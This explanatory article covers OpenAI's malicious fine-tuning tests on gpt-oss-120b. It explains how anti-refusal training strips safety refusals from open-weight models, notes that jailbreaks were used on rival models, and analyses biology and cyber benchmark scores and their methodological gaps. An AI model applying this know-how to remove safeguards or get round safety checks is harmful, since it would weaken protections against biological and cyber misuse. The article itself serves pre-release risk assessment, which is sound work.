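# Worst-case fine-tuning tests in decisions to release open-weight models

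## Open weights, fine-tuning and safety tests before release

A worst-case fine-tuning test is a safety test that an AI developer can run before it publishes a model for anyone to download. The developer trains a private copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in a field such as biology, then measures how capable the copy has become. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two language models it published in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) named the method malicious fine-tuning (MFT) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI used the results in deciding to release the model, and hoped other developers would adopt the method.

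### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next fragment. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside that function. They start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps, over trillions of fragments of text, until the predictions become good. Everything the trained model can do depends on these numbers.

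An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The developer may still keep the training data and training code private. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters, and according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it takes up 60.8 gibibytes and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Training it took 2.1 million processor-hours, and anyone can download the result for free.

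Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data or tasks. It costs far less than building a model from scratch because it starts from the existing weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with the desired answers, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. A hospital can use either method to adapt a model to its records, and a software firm can do the same with its code, but both methods work the same way for harmful purposes.

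### How refusals get in, and how they come out

After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a weapon. Developers then fine-tune it to refuse harmful requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of open-weight models, describes this process. Meta collected adversarial prompts, which ask for something harmful, and borderline prompts, which only sound harmful, such as one asking how to steal the spotlight from a best friend. Annotators wrote careful responses to these prompts, and Meta trained the models on a mixture of those responses and ordinary helpful answers. Meta then trained the models on pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompt, so that they learned to favour the good one. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written safety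 policy before it answers.

Refusals are a pattern in the same weights as everything else the model learned, so someone who has the weights can reverse this training by giving the model examples of compliance or rewarding it for complying. This is called anti-refusal training, and researchers call the result a helpful-only model. Most of the knowledge behind the refused answers is still there, because refusal training taught the model to withhold it and did not erase it. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the data before the first round of training, as OpenAI did with hazardous biology for gpt-oss. Anti-refusal training can't easily draw out knowledge the model never learned, though an attacker can try to teach it the missing material.

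The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (August 2026) reported that its engineers and the non-profit FAR.AI had tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. Many people who want a model without safeguards don't need to train anything. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted roughly 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that were explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Removing safeguards once took time and deep expertise, but it became much more accessible in the months before May 2026, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

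Researchers are working on models that resist hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper, careful selection of training data improves resistance about tenfold, but current techniques withstand only a few dozen steps of such fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred. That would stop a casual attempt, but not someone prepared to train for longer.

### Hosted and downloaded models

The same weakness matters less when the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer sees the requests and can filter them, close accounts, fix faults quickly or withdraw the model. In a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4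 in their operations. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

A developer can publish filters alongside its weights. Meta released Llama 3 together with Llama Guard 3, a small separate model that checks prompts and responses for forbidden content. Businesses that want a safe product will install the filter, but it doesn't stop attackers, because they will run the model without it.

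Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, traced both the benefits and the risks of open models to the same few properties, among them that users can customise the models freely and that developers can hardly monitor their use. The NTIA's report on open weights credited them with bringing less wealthy researchers into the field and spreading market power beyond a few large companies. An open letter from Microsoft (2026) makes a similar case, based on competition and users' control over the technology they rely on. But the stakes rise as models become more capable, and open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that puts the gap at six months to a year.

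### Three grades of test

What a safety test can tell a developer about an open release depends on which version of the model it tests.

The as-released test uses the model as the developer will publish it, with its refusals in place. It shows how the model will respond to ordinary users and to people who ask for something dangerous without much effort or skill. Because the test measures behaviour, a low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model lacks the ability or only that it refused to use it.

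In a helpful-only test, the developer first removes the model's refusals and then asks the same questions, so the score reflects what the model can already do rather than its willingness to answer. This approximates what an attacker could get from the model with modest means, or by downloading somebody else's uncensored copy.

In the domain-trained test, the developer removes the refusals and also trains the model in the dangerous field, using specialist data, practice tasks and tools such as a web browser. The aim is to estimate what a skilled, well-funded attacker could build from the published weights. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning is one example. The estimate's usefulness depends on the threat model (the stated assumptions about the attacker's skill, data and money) and on elicitation (bringing out a model's full ability through training, tools, prompts or repeated attempts). If the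 developer trains the model badly, the estimate will be too low.

On Gryphon Free Response, a biology test OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the released gpt-oss model scores about 0% because it refuses every time. After malicious fine-tuning, the same model scores higher than human experts, who score about 20%. The test consists of long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. A second language model grades the answers against a detailed rubric.

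The first figure alone badly understates what gpt-oss could contribute to an attack. The second also needs careful reading, because the fine-tuning combined anti-refusal training with biology data and web-browsing practice. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement across their biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. Separating the two effects requires a helpful-only version as a middle point, which OpenAI made. The gap between the grades also depends on the questions. Most of OpenAI's other biology tests cover ordinary laboratory work, which the released model seldom refuses to discuss, so removing refusals could make little difference to those scores.

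### What developers reported before 2025

Developers of open-weight models had earlier estimated harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues presented their method as a correction to this practice, citing two 2024 reports, Meta's on Llama 3 and Google's on its small Gemma models.

Meta tested the safety of Llama 3 mainly by prompting it, which leaves the weights unchanged. Its main measures were the violation rate, the share of responses that break a safety policy, and the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly turns down. Meta tracked the two together because a model that refused every request would never break a policy but would be useless. The benchmarks held more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language. Meta's red team, the staff who attacked the model to find its faults, also concentrated on prompts,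 including role play, hypothetical framings and requests that escalate over a long conversation.

Meta tested dangerous capabilities separately. In one study, 62 volunteers attempted a hacking challenge using only the internet, then a second one of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3 405B, the largest model. In another, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 models that Meta had equipped with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of scientific papers. Neither study found a significant advantage from using the model. Studies with human participants can show effects that a question-and-answer benchmark misses. But Meta did not describe removing the refusals from the models it gave participants, or training those models in weapons or hacking, so the results apply to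 Llama 3 as released, plus tools.

*Gemma* (2024) reports safety scores for toxic language, social bias and truthfulness, rather than refusal, and sets them beside those of a comparable model from the French company Mistral. These scores describe the model as released and have little bearing on weapons. Google wrote that it could not prevent bad actors from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious ends, despite its terms of use, and that no established framework existed for evaluating the harms of open models. It argued that releasing Gemma would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger systems were already accessible. That was plausible for a model of at most 7 billion parameters in early 2024, but Google listed no test of a modified Gemma to support it.

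In a March 2024 comment to the NTIA, OpenAI argued that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. The gpt-oss model card repeats this passage. OpenAI wanted assessments of catastrophic risk for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, but thought nobody should expect them for much cheaper models, where testing could use up a large part of the budget.

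OpenAI wrote the idea into its internal rules a year later. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company handles the most severe risks, calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, and gives fine-tuning as the example of what to add if the company will release the weights. It also treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do, since tools and techniques keep improving.

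### Absolute risk, marginal risk and High capability

To judge from a test score whether a release is acceptable, a developer needs something to compare the score with, and there are two candidates.

Absolute risk is how dangerous a model is in itself, judged against a fixed limit. OpenAI's limit is the High capability level in its framework, at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give meaningful help to a novice with only a basic technical background in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, it reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A higher level, Critical, covers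 entirely new routes to severe harm. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a High model, which is much harder when users can remove the safeguards.

The biology definition of High uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring a model's help, so the threshold stays fixed no matter how many capable models other companies release. OpenAI kept this wording almost unchanged in the second of three risk tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet newer laws in California and the European Union.

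Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. Kapoor and Bommasani developed a framework for assessing it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, summarises its six steps. An assessor specifies the threat model, works out the risk and the defences that exist without the open model, presents evidence of the risk the release would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. When Kapoor and Bommasani surveyed the research in 2024, they found too little evidence to properly characterise the marginal risk of open models for misuses including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

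The two standards can lead to different results for the same model. Suppose a developer's fixed limit is 60 points on a test and the best open-weight model so far scores 50. A new model that scores 53 adds little risk, and so do successors at 56 and 59. The next one, at 62, also adds only three points but exceeds the limit. Wallace and colleagues warn of this kind of drift and advise developers to consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. Their own case for releasing gpt-oss drew on both.

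## OpenAI's biology test of gpt-oss

A worst-case estimate depends on who the attacker is. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker who knew machine learning well, had strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, could collect specialist data on harmful subjects, and had a large compute budget, which they suggested would be seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can do a great deal of extra training on a finished model but lacks the expertise and compute to build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Anyone who could do that would have little need of gpt-oss, so OpenAI's decision whether to release it would hardly affect them.

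The limit probably has more to do with expertise than with money. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which at two dollars an hour would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. But that covers only the final run, not data, staff or failed experiments.

OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for novices, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that assembling some of their training data takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have. They saw training on this data as a way to estimate an upper bound on how much the model could help a novice. A novice could still use such a model, because a skilled person could do the training and share the result, as people already do with uncensored models.

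Fine-tuning for ordinary science could also unintentionally make a model more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues mention this possibility, but their threat model covers only part of it. It does not cover, for example, a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviewed OpenAI's method, gave this example.

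OpenAI simulated an attacker with better tools than most real attackers would have. It used the reinforcement learning system that it uses to train its own reasoning models, and it ran gpt-oss at the highest reasoning setting throughout. Because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, Wallace and colleagues didn't expect its general ability to change dramatically, so they looked for improvements in narrow, high-risk areas.

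### Removing the refusals

OpenAI's anti-refusal training used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe prompts. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company had made helpful-only versions of other models in the same way, including ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users.

Rewarding compliance could damage a model, for instance by teaching it to agree without thinking. The test would then underestimate what a more careful attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues found that mildly tuning the training settings was enough to avoid this. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

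### Training in biology

The biology stage was a further run of reinforcement learning with two main ingredients, a web browser and specialist data.

Ordinary gpt-oss can already use a browser. OpenAI trained it to browse better because the company's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biological-risk tests. During training, the model alternated between reasoning, calling the browser and reading the results. OpenAI reused the browsing data from Deep Research, its product for long research tasks on the web.

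The specialist data came from public collections of biology and chemistry questions and from OpenAI's own datasets, including one on tacit knowledge (practical know-how that rarely gets into print) that it had created with Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI also mixed in the anti-refusal data, so the model kept learning to comply while it learned biology.

Early experiments showed that gpt-oss lagged furthest behind human experts in debugging laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. OpenAI therefore built another dataset by having o3, one of its hosted reasoning models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find the errors. METR had recommended training data of this kind after seeing an early draft of the method.

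### Scores and expert baselines

OpenAI measured the result with four internal benchmarks. The table gives the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues reported for each version of gpt-oss and for the comparison models. The last row combines the expert baselines from the paper and the model card.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
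| gpt-oss-120b, refusals in place | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, helpful-only | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with browsing and biology data | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, helpful-only, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
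| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 (consensus), 63 (80th percentile) | about 20 | 54 (disputed label), 42 (median) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

These scores come from a near-final version of gpt-oss, while those in the model card come from the version OpenAI released, so the two sets are not exactly comparable.

OpenAI graded answers to the long-form questions, the Gryphon Free Response test, with a version of its o1-preview model that had no safety training, after checking the grader's agreement with a biosecurity expert. gpt-oss's score rose from 0% to 62.5% when OpenAI removed its refusals, and adding browsing and biology data raised it by only nine more points. All the models, including the rival open ones, scored at least three times the human baseline, which OpenAI describes as approximate. Because every model did this well, the test is of little use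 for deciding whether one of them is too dangerous to release.

OpenAI also built the multiple-choice tacit-knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific. Some questions are obscure to anyone outside the field, and answering them may require tracking down a paper's author. Others concern faults that people discover only by trying a protocol themselves. The questions were never published, so models can't have seen them in training. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 75.7%, and nearly all of its improvement came from browsing.

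That score is below one expert baseline and above another. The consensus baseline, which uses the answer that most experts chose on each question, is 80%, and no model reached it. The model card also gives the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores, which is 63%. Every model exceeded that, including gpt-oss before any malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues mention only the 80%. The individual figure seems at least as relevant to judging whether a model could stand in for a knowledgeable colleague, since a novice who found one expert to ask would not normally have a panel of them.

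ProtocolQA tests whether a model can debug common published laboratory protocols. FutureHouse, a research organisation that applies AI to science, wrote the original multiple-choice questions. OpenAI turned 108 of them into short-answer questions, which are harder and closer to real laboratory work. Each question introduces a serious error into a protocol, describes the result of following it, and asks how to fix it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, grades the answers. Because the original protocols are online, OpenAI blocked the browser from certain sites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating, and reviewed every flagged attempt by hand.

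Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 28.2%, about half the main expert baseline of 54%. The expert scores came from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% as the 80th percentile of expert accuracy, while OpenAI calls it the consensus expert baseline in the model card and also gives a median of 42%. The percentile label is probably right, because Wallace and colleagues define consensus, for the tacit-knowledge test, as the experts' most common choice, and it's hard to see how that would work with free-text answers. The discrepancy makes little difference to the finding, because gpt-oss also scored well below the median.

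An earlier version of the ProtocolQA test made models look better than they were, according to METR. OpenAI fixed the problem and retested every model.

For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that could not be found online. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions for each protocol, introducing a realistic mistake (in how someone homogenises a tissue, for example) and describing the failed result. OpenAI kept 52 protocols from more than 100 submissions. Twelve experts answered one question per protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions.

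Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7%, below the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4%. This gap is smaller than the one on ProtocolQA and is based on less data. It amounts to five or six questions, and with only twelve experts, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so a different dozen could have changed it by several points. Still, no model in the comparison reached the 80th-percentile expert score, and the benchmark avoids ProtocolQA's main weakness because neither the protocols nor their errors were available to learn from.

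The model card also includes a fifth test, 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. All the models scored above the average human baseline of 40%. Wallace and colleagues replaced this test with a newer version, which they ran with SecureBio as part of a separate set of external tests.

### How much the fine-tuning added

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool, and the scores support this. The specialist data added 4.6 points on the long-form questions, 2.6 on ProtocolQA, 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench and 0.3 on tacit knowledge. OpenAI had devoted a whole dataset to the weakness on ProtocolQA, but the gain there amounts to about three questions out of 108 and could be due to chance. At scores near 25%, the 95% margin of error for one pass through 108 questions is about plus or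 minus eight points, so chance could also explain the four-point drop on ProtocolQA after anti-refusal training.

An attacker who removed the refusals and got the model to browse well would have come within five points of OpenAI's best version on every test, without the specialist data and probably without anything close to a seven-figure budget. The estimate therefore depends less on its assumptions about money than one might expect.

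But small gains could mean either that gpt-oss was already close to the limit of what further training could draw out of it, or that OpenAI's training was not good enough to find more. Wallace and colleagues concede that their data was fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely. They also kept the software around the model simple. Other researchers had improved performance by having one agent track progress and delegate tasks to others, and a determined attacker could do the same.

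OpenAI did look for further gains in two other places, and found none in either.

One method was majority voting, which Wallace and colleagues call consensus@k. Several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question independently, and the most common answer counts. Raising the number of copies did not improve the tacit-knowledge score. Voting helps when a model's mistakes are scattered at random, because the errors then split the vote, but not when the model makes the same mistake nearly every time. Voting helped the human experts more on this test, perhaps because different people know different things while copies of one model share the same gaps. The experts' consensus scored 80%, compared with 63% for the 80th-percentile individual.

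This null result covers a single benchmark. METR had asked for plots of how performance changes with extra computation in both biology and cybersecurity, and noted that OpenAI supplied a plot for only one test. Majority voting is hard to apply to ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench because they require free-text answers. Other methods could be used on them, such as generating many answers and having a second model choose the best. Wallace and colleagues say this might have raised scores.

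OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, reusing GPT-4o's filters, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. If those cuts had weakened the model in biology, an attacker might be able to restore the lost ability by training it on biology texts. To check, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. The two models had similar general ability, with OpenAI reporting scores of 81.4% for o4-mini and 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA's hardest subset. Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss and expected it to do better in biology.

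Filtering biology data out of training seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss's biology capabilities, since it performed about as well on the biology tests as a model trained without the filtering. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering produced no easy safety gains and that attackers may not get quick gains by putting the data back.

The second conclusion calls for some caution because the comparison mainly tests the halving of ordinary biology data and is much weaker evidence about the filter for hazardous material. o4-mini and gpt-oss may also differ in other ways that affect their scores. Halving the biology data still leaves much of it in place, so the result doesn't contradict Casper's finding that careful data selection makes models harder to fine-tune for harm. OpenAI also didn't test whether an attacker could restore the filtered documents through additional pre-training.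 Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that such training might add more than reinforcement learning did, because many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge rather than reasoning. This is probably the largest gap in the biology test, since the assumed attacker has the budget to try it.

### Comparison with o3

To judge absolute risk, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already determined to be below High capability. If gpt-oss remained weaker than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, it should also be below High. This comparison was important because OpenAI's newest models were already at the threshold. By August 2025 it was treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

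OpenAI compared gpt-oss to a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing, which represented what an attacker might get out of a hosted model by evading its refusals or breaking a harmful question into harmless parts. This o3 did not receive the extra biology training that gpt-oss did, so gpt-oss had an advantage in the comparison.

gpt-oss scored 11 points lower than o3 on ProtocolQA and 6.5 points lower on TroubleshootingBench. On the long-form questions, gpt-oss scored 71.5% and o3 scored 72.0%. The difference on tacit knowledge was too small to matter, and the sources conflict on which model did better. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead in their text, but the scores in their chart put o3 ahead by 1.2 points, and o3 is also the highest scorer in the model card.

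Fine-tuned gpt-oss therefore seems to match o3 in its knowledge of how biological threats come about, but is worse at working out why an experiment has failed. The case for placing it below High depends heavily on that weakness. METR pointed out that o3 was close to the High threshold and had exceeded the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. (On tacit knowledge, METR must mean the 63% baseline, since o3 did not reach 80%.) That left ProtocolQA as the test most likely to determine whether a model counted as High.

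Fine-tuned gpt-oss would have had to nearly double its ProtocolQA score to reach 54%. Neither plausible errors in the baseline nor the gains from any method OpenAI tried are nearly large enough to close that gap. It is less certain what the score means for a novice in a laboratory, because Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as benign proxies for key bottleneck steps, and nobody in these tests attempted an experiment with the model's help. According to the model card, gpt-oss also can't process images, which limits its use when someone must judge a result by eye.

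### Comparison with rival open-weight models

Marginal risk depends on how a new model compares with those an attacker could already download. For this comparison, OpenAI chose three strong models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It began with DeepSeek R1 and added the other two when they came out partway through the work.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was the strongest of the four models overall, but not on every test. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, 4.4 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA, and behind both DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 on the long-form questions. Wallace and colleagues consider those differences to be within the noise. They found a statistically significant lead only on TroubleshootingBench, where the fine-tuned model scored about seven points above the best rival and even gpt-oss as released was significantly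 ahead. That test has 52 questions, so those leads correspond to between two and four more correct answers.

The comparison was unequal, however, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser but tested the three rival models without either. It used jailbreaks (prompts written to evade a model's safeguards) and repeated sampling to get past the rivals' refusals, so their scores on the long-form questions reflect ability rather than willingness to answer. The first version of the model card, which OpenAI published with the weights, doesn't mention the jailbreaks in its account of that test, but a later version does.

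Wallace and colleagues explain that they didn't have the capacity to fine-tune every model, and acknowledge that they were underestimating the rivals' worst-case capabilities. OpenAI measured the gap between fine-tuned gpt-oss and rivals that hadn't received the same treatment. If that treatment would raise a rival's score, the extra ability that the release would give an attacker is smaller than the measured gap. The unequal comparison therefore exaggerates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which makes a finding that the risk is small more credible.

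The effect could be substantial on the tacit knowledge test, where browsing raised the helpful-only gpt-oss's score by more than eight points. If browsing raised Kimi K2's score by only two points, Kimi K2 would overtake the fine-tuned gpt-oss. But on TroubleshootingBench, browsing and biology data together added just two points to gpt-oss's score. If the rivals gained no more than that, gpt-oss would keep most of its lead on the test that best represents unpublished, hands-on laboratory work.

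The same bias could hide absolute risk. If the rival models would score higher after fine-tuning, attackers already have access to more dangerous capabilities than OpenAI measured. A release can look safe by comparison because existing models are more dangerous than anyone knows.

Scores also leave out some of what makes a model useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues name how easy it is to fine-tune, how easy it is to run and how often it invents facts. The first two probably increase the risk from gpt-oss. It runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger and need far more hardware to run and retrain. This hardly matters to an attacker with a million dollars or more to spend, but for one with a few thousand dollars, a smaller model with the same score could add significantly to what was already available. OpenAI's comparison would not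 detect that increase in risk.

The two documents also state the marginal-risk finding differently. The model card's introduction says that on most tests at least one rival model nearly matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues make a similar claim about gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning and without browsing, which they consider the closest equivalent to how they ran the rivals. Their comparison is fairer to the models as they stand, but the model card's claim is harder to meet because it compares the worst case for gpt-oss with rivals that nobody had tried to improve. The scores in the table clearly support the model card's claim for tacit knowledge and the long-form questions, support it less clearly for ProtocolQA, and do not support it for TroubleshootingBench.

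## OpenAI's cybersecurity test and the decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a second malicious fine-tuning experiment to see how capable gpt-oss could become at hacking. It assumed the same skilled, well-funded attacker as in biology, but its main concern shifted from helping novices to helping advanced groups that already know how to break into systems. Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from such groups, which could use AI to attack on a much larger scale. Helping them write code a little faster would not change much. The model would have to carry out long parts of an attack by itself, so OpenAI tested gpt-oss as an agent, which works towards a goal over many steps by running commands and reading the results.

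### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a hacking puzzle. The organiser hides a short piece of text, called the flag, in a program or on a server, and contestants submit it to prove that they found a way in. A computer can check the answer instantly, which makes these challenges convenient for testing models and training them by reinforcement learning.

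OpenAI used public challenges from competitions such as CSAW, SEKAI CTF and Google CTF. In some, the contestant attacks a vulnerable website over a network. In others, the contestant analyses a finished program to find its weakness, feeds a running program inputs that make it reveal the flag, or breaks the encryption that protects the flag. An in-house expert sorted the challenges into high school, collegiate and professional levels. According to OpenAI's model card, every collegiate and professional challenge takes at least two exploitation steps in sequence and can't be solved by copying a textbook example.

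A cyber range is closer to a real attack, because the model has to plan an operation in a simulated computer network and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI had five scenarios, four easy and one medium. In the easy ones, the model has to gain higher access rights in a small network; set up a channel for controlling an isolated machine; get cloud login details out of a badly written web server and use them to open a path to its target; or exploit a chain of basic weaknesses that takes no deep expertise at any step. In the medium one, it attacks an online shop, moving between several machines and exploiting an unprotected server, a database flaw and leaked login details. Wallace and colleagues note that even this scenario is simpler than a real company's network.

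OpenAI designed each scenario to run with three levels of help. In the normal version, the model gets only the goal and a key for logging in. In the version with hints, it also gets a rough plan, and in the third version it gets part of the code for a solution.

### Training on 264 challenges

OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges, drawn from the high school, collegiate and uncategorised sets. The model worked in a Linux terminal with standard hacking tools installed, where it alternated between reasoning, running commands and reading their output. OpenAI held back the professional challenges for the final test, so that a high score would reflect skill rather than practice on the same problems. It also held back Cybench, a public set of similar challenges, and used the model's score on it to decide when to stop training.

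The model could also browse the web, so it could have cheated by finding solutions, which people often publish after a competition. OpenAI had o3 search for every web domain that carried a solution or the source code for any of the challenges, repeated the search a few times, and blocked all the domains o3 found. It also blocked any page containing a challenge's flag or name, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. Wallace and colleagues saw no cases of the model using the browser to cheat.

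These precautions have two weaknesses. First, the professional challenges are public, so gpt-oss's original training data may have included solutions to some of them, and blocking websites does not address that. Prior exposure to solutions would make the model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error. Second, sites that host solutions may also host legitimate reference material. Blocking whole domains would cut the model off from material that a real attacker could still use, which could make the model look less capable than it is.

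### Scores on the challenges and ranges

The training seems to have raised gpt-oss's score on professional challenges slightly, but the improvement was within the margin of error. The trained model still scored below o3, by three percentage points according to OpenAI. OpenAI could not use the collegiate challenges to judge the trained model because it had trained the model on them. On those challenges, o3 came first and the ordinary gpt-oss second.

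The margins of error should probably be wider than reported. Wallace and colleagues describe them as 95% confidence intervals but say they used the 5th and 95th percentiles of their resampled scores, which would give a 90% interval. They also resampled only the attempts at each challenge, not the challenges themselves, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from which challenges were in the set. Correcting either problem would make both the gain from training and the three-point gap to o3 harder to distinguish from zero.

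The gap matters less in cybersecurity than in biology, where o3 was close to the High threshold. OpenAI had judged o3 and ChatGPT agent to be well below High in cybersecurity, so gpt-oss could have matched o3 without changing the conclusion. In the model card, OpenAI describes the performance of gpt-oss and o3 as comparable. OpenAI did not remove o3's refusals for this comparison because o3 refused only 0.7% of the time.

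The comparison has no human baseline. Wallace and colleagues expected that a cybersecurity professional could solve all the cyber ranges and most of the challenges, but had not measured this. They also considered the tests better at ruling out High capability than at establishing it, because a model that does badly on the puzzles lacks skills that an autonomous attack would need, while one that does well could still fail in a real network.

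The clearest result came from the cyber ranges, where every model, including o3 and the trained version of gpt-oss, scored 0% without help, even on the scenarios that OpenAI considered easy. OpenAI ran 30 trials. If that means 30 per scenario, a model that succeeds in one of every 20 attempts on average would still have about a one-in-five chance of failing them all, so a zero on one scenario is weaker evidence than it seems. Zeros on all five scenarios are much stronger evidence, because the same model would almost never fail 150 times in a row, but they don't show how close a model is to its first success.

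OpenAI's two documents conflict on whether any model succeeded when given hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that some succeeded with them. According to the model card, no model could solve any scenario "unaided or with hints", and the copy on OpenAI's website still included this sentence in June 2026.

The difference matters for the threat that OpenAI described. A hint is a rough plan of the attack, and an experienced hacking group can write its own plans. The group could hand over some of its work to a model that can carry out such a plan, even if the model could not manage without one, but a model that fails even with a plan would be much less useful to them.

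### Why the training added so little

Removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the improvement in biology, but neither helped with hacking. gpt-oss never refused any of the cybersecurity tasks, so anti-refusal training had nothing to remove. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone could get the full measured ability from the published model without modifying it.

Browsing contributed almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues used a second model to classify the attempts. The trained gpt-oss did not try to browse in 74% of them, and browsing turned up information that helped with the task in only 4%. The blocked domains may explain part of this, but they can't explain why the model so seldom tried to browse.

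Most of the failures came from weaknesses in working as an agent rather than from gaps in hacking knowledge. The model misjudged how long its tools would run before timing out, wasted time on slow commands, and made formatting mistakes in tool calls. It abandoned promising approaches too soon and sometimes guessed the flag instead of continuing to look for it. In the cyber ranges, it made too little use of the hints. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent before this experiment, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that 264 more challenges made little difference.

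That explanation is plausible, but it also means an attacker might do better. More capable software around the model could make up for its poor time management and tendency to lose track of the task, and OpenAI kept that software simple here too. The training data was also uneven. It covered cryptography puzzles well but included no real, previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI warns that its capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds and that better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially, which is a problem for a test meant to measure the worst case.

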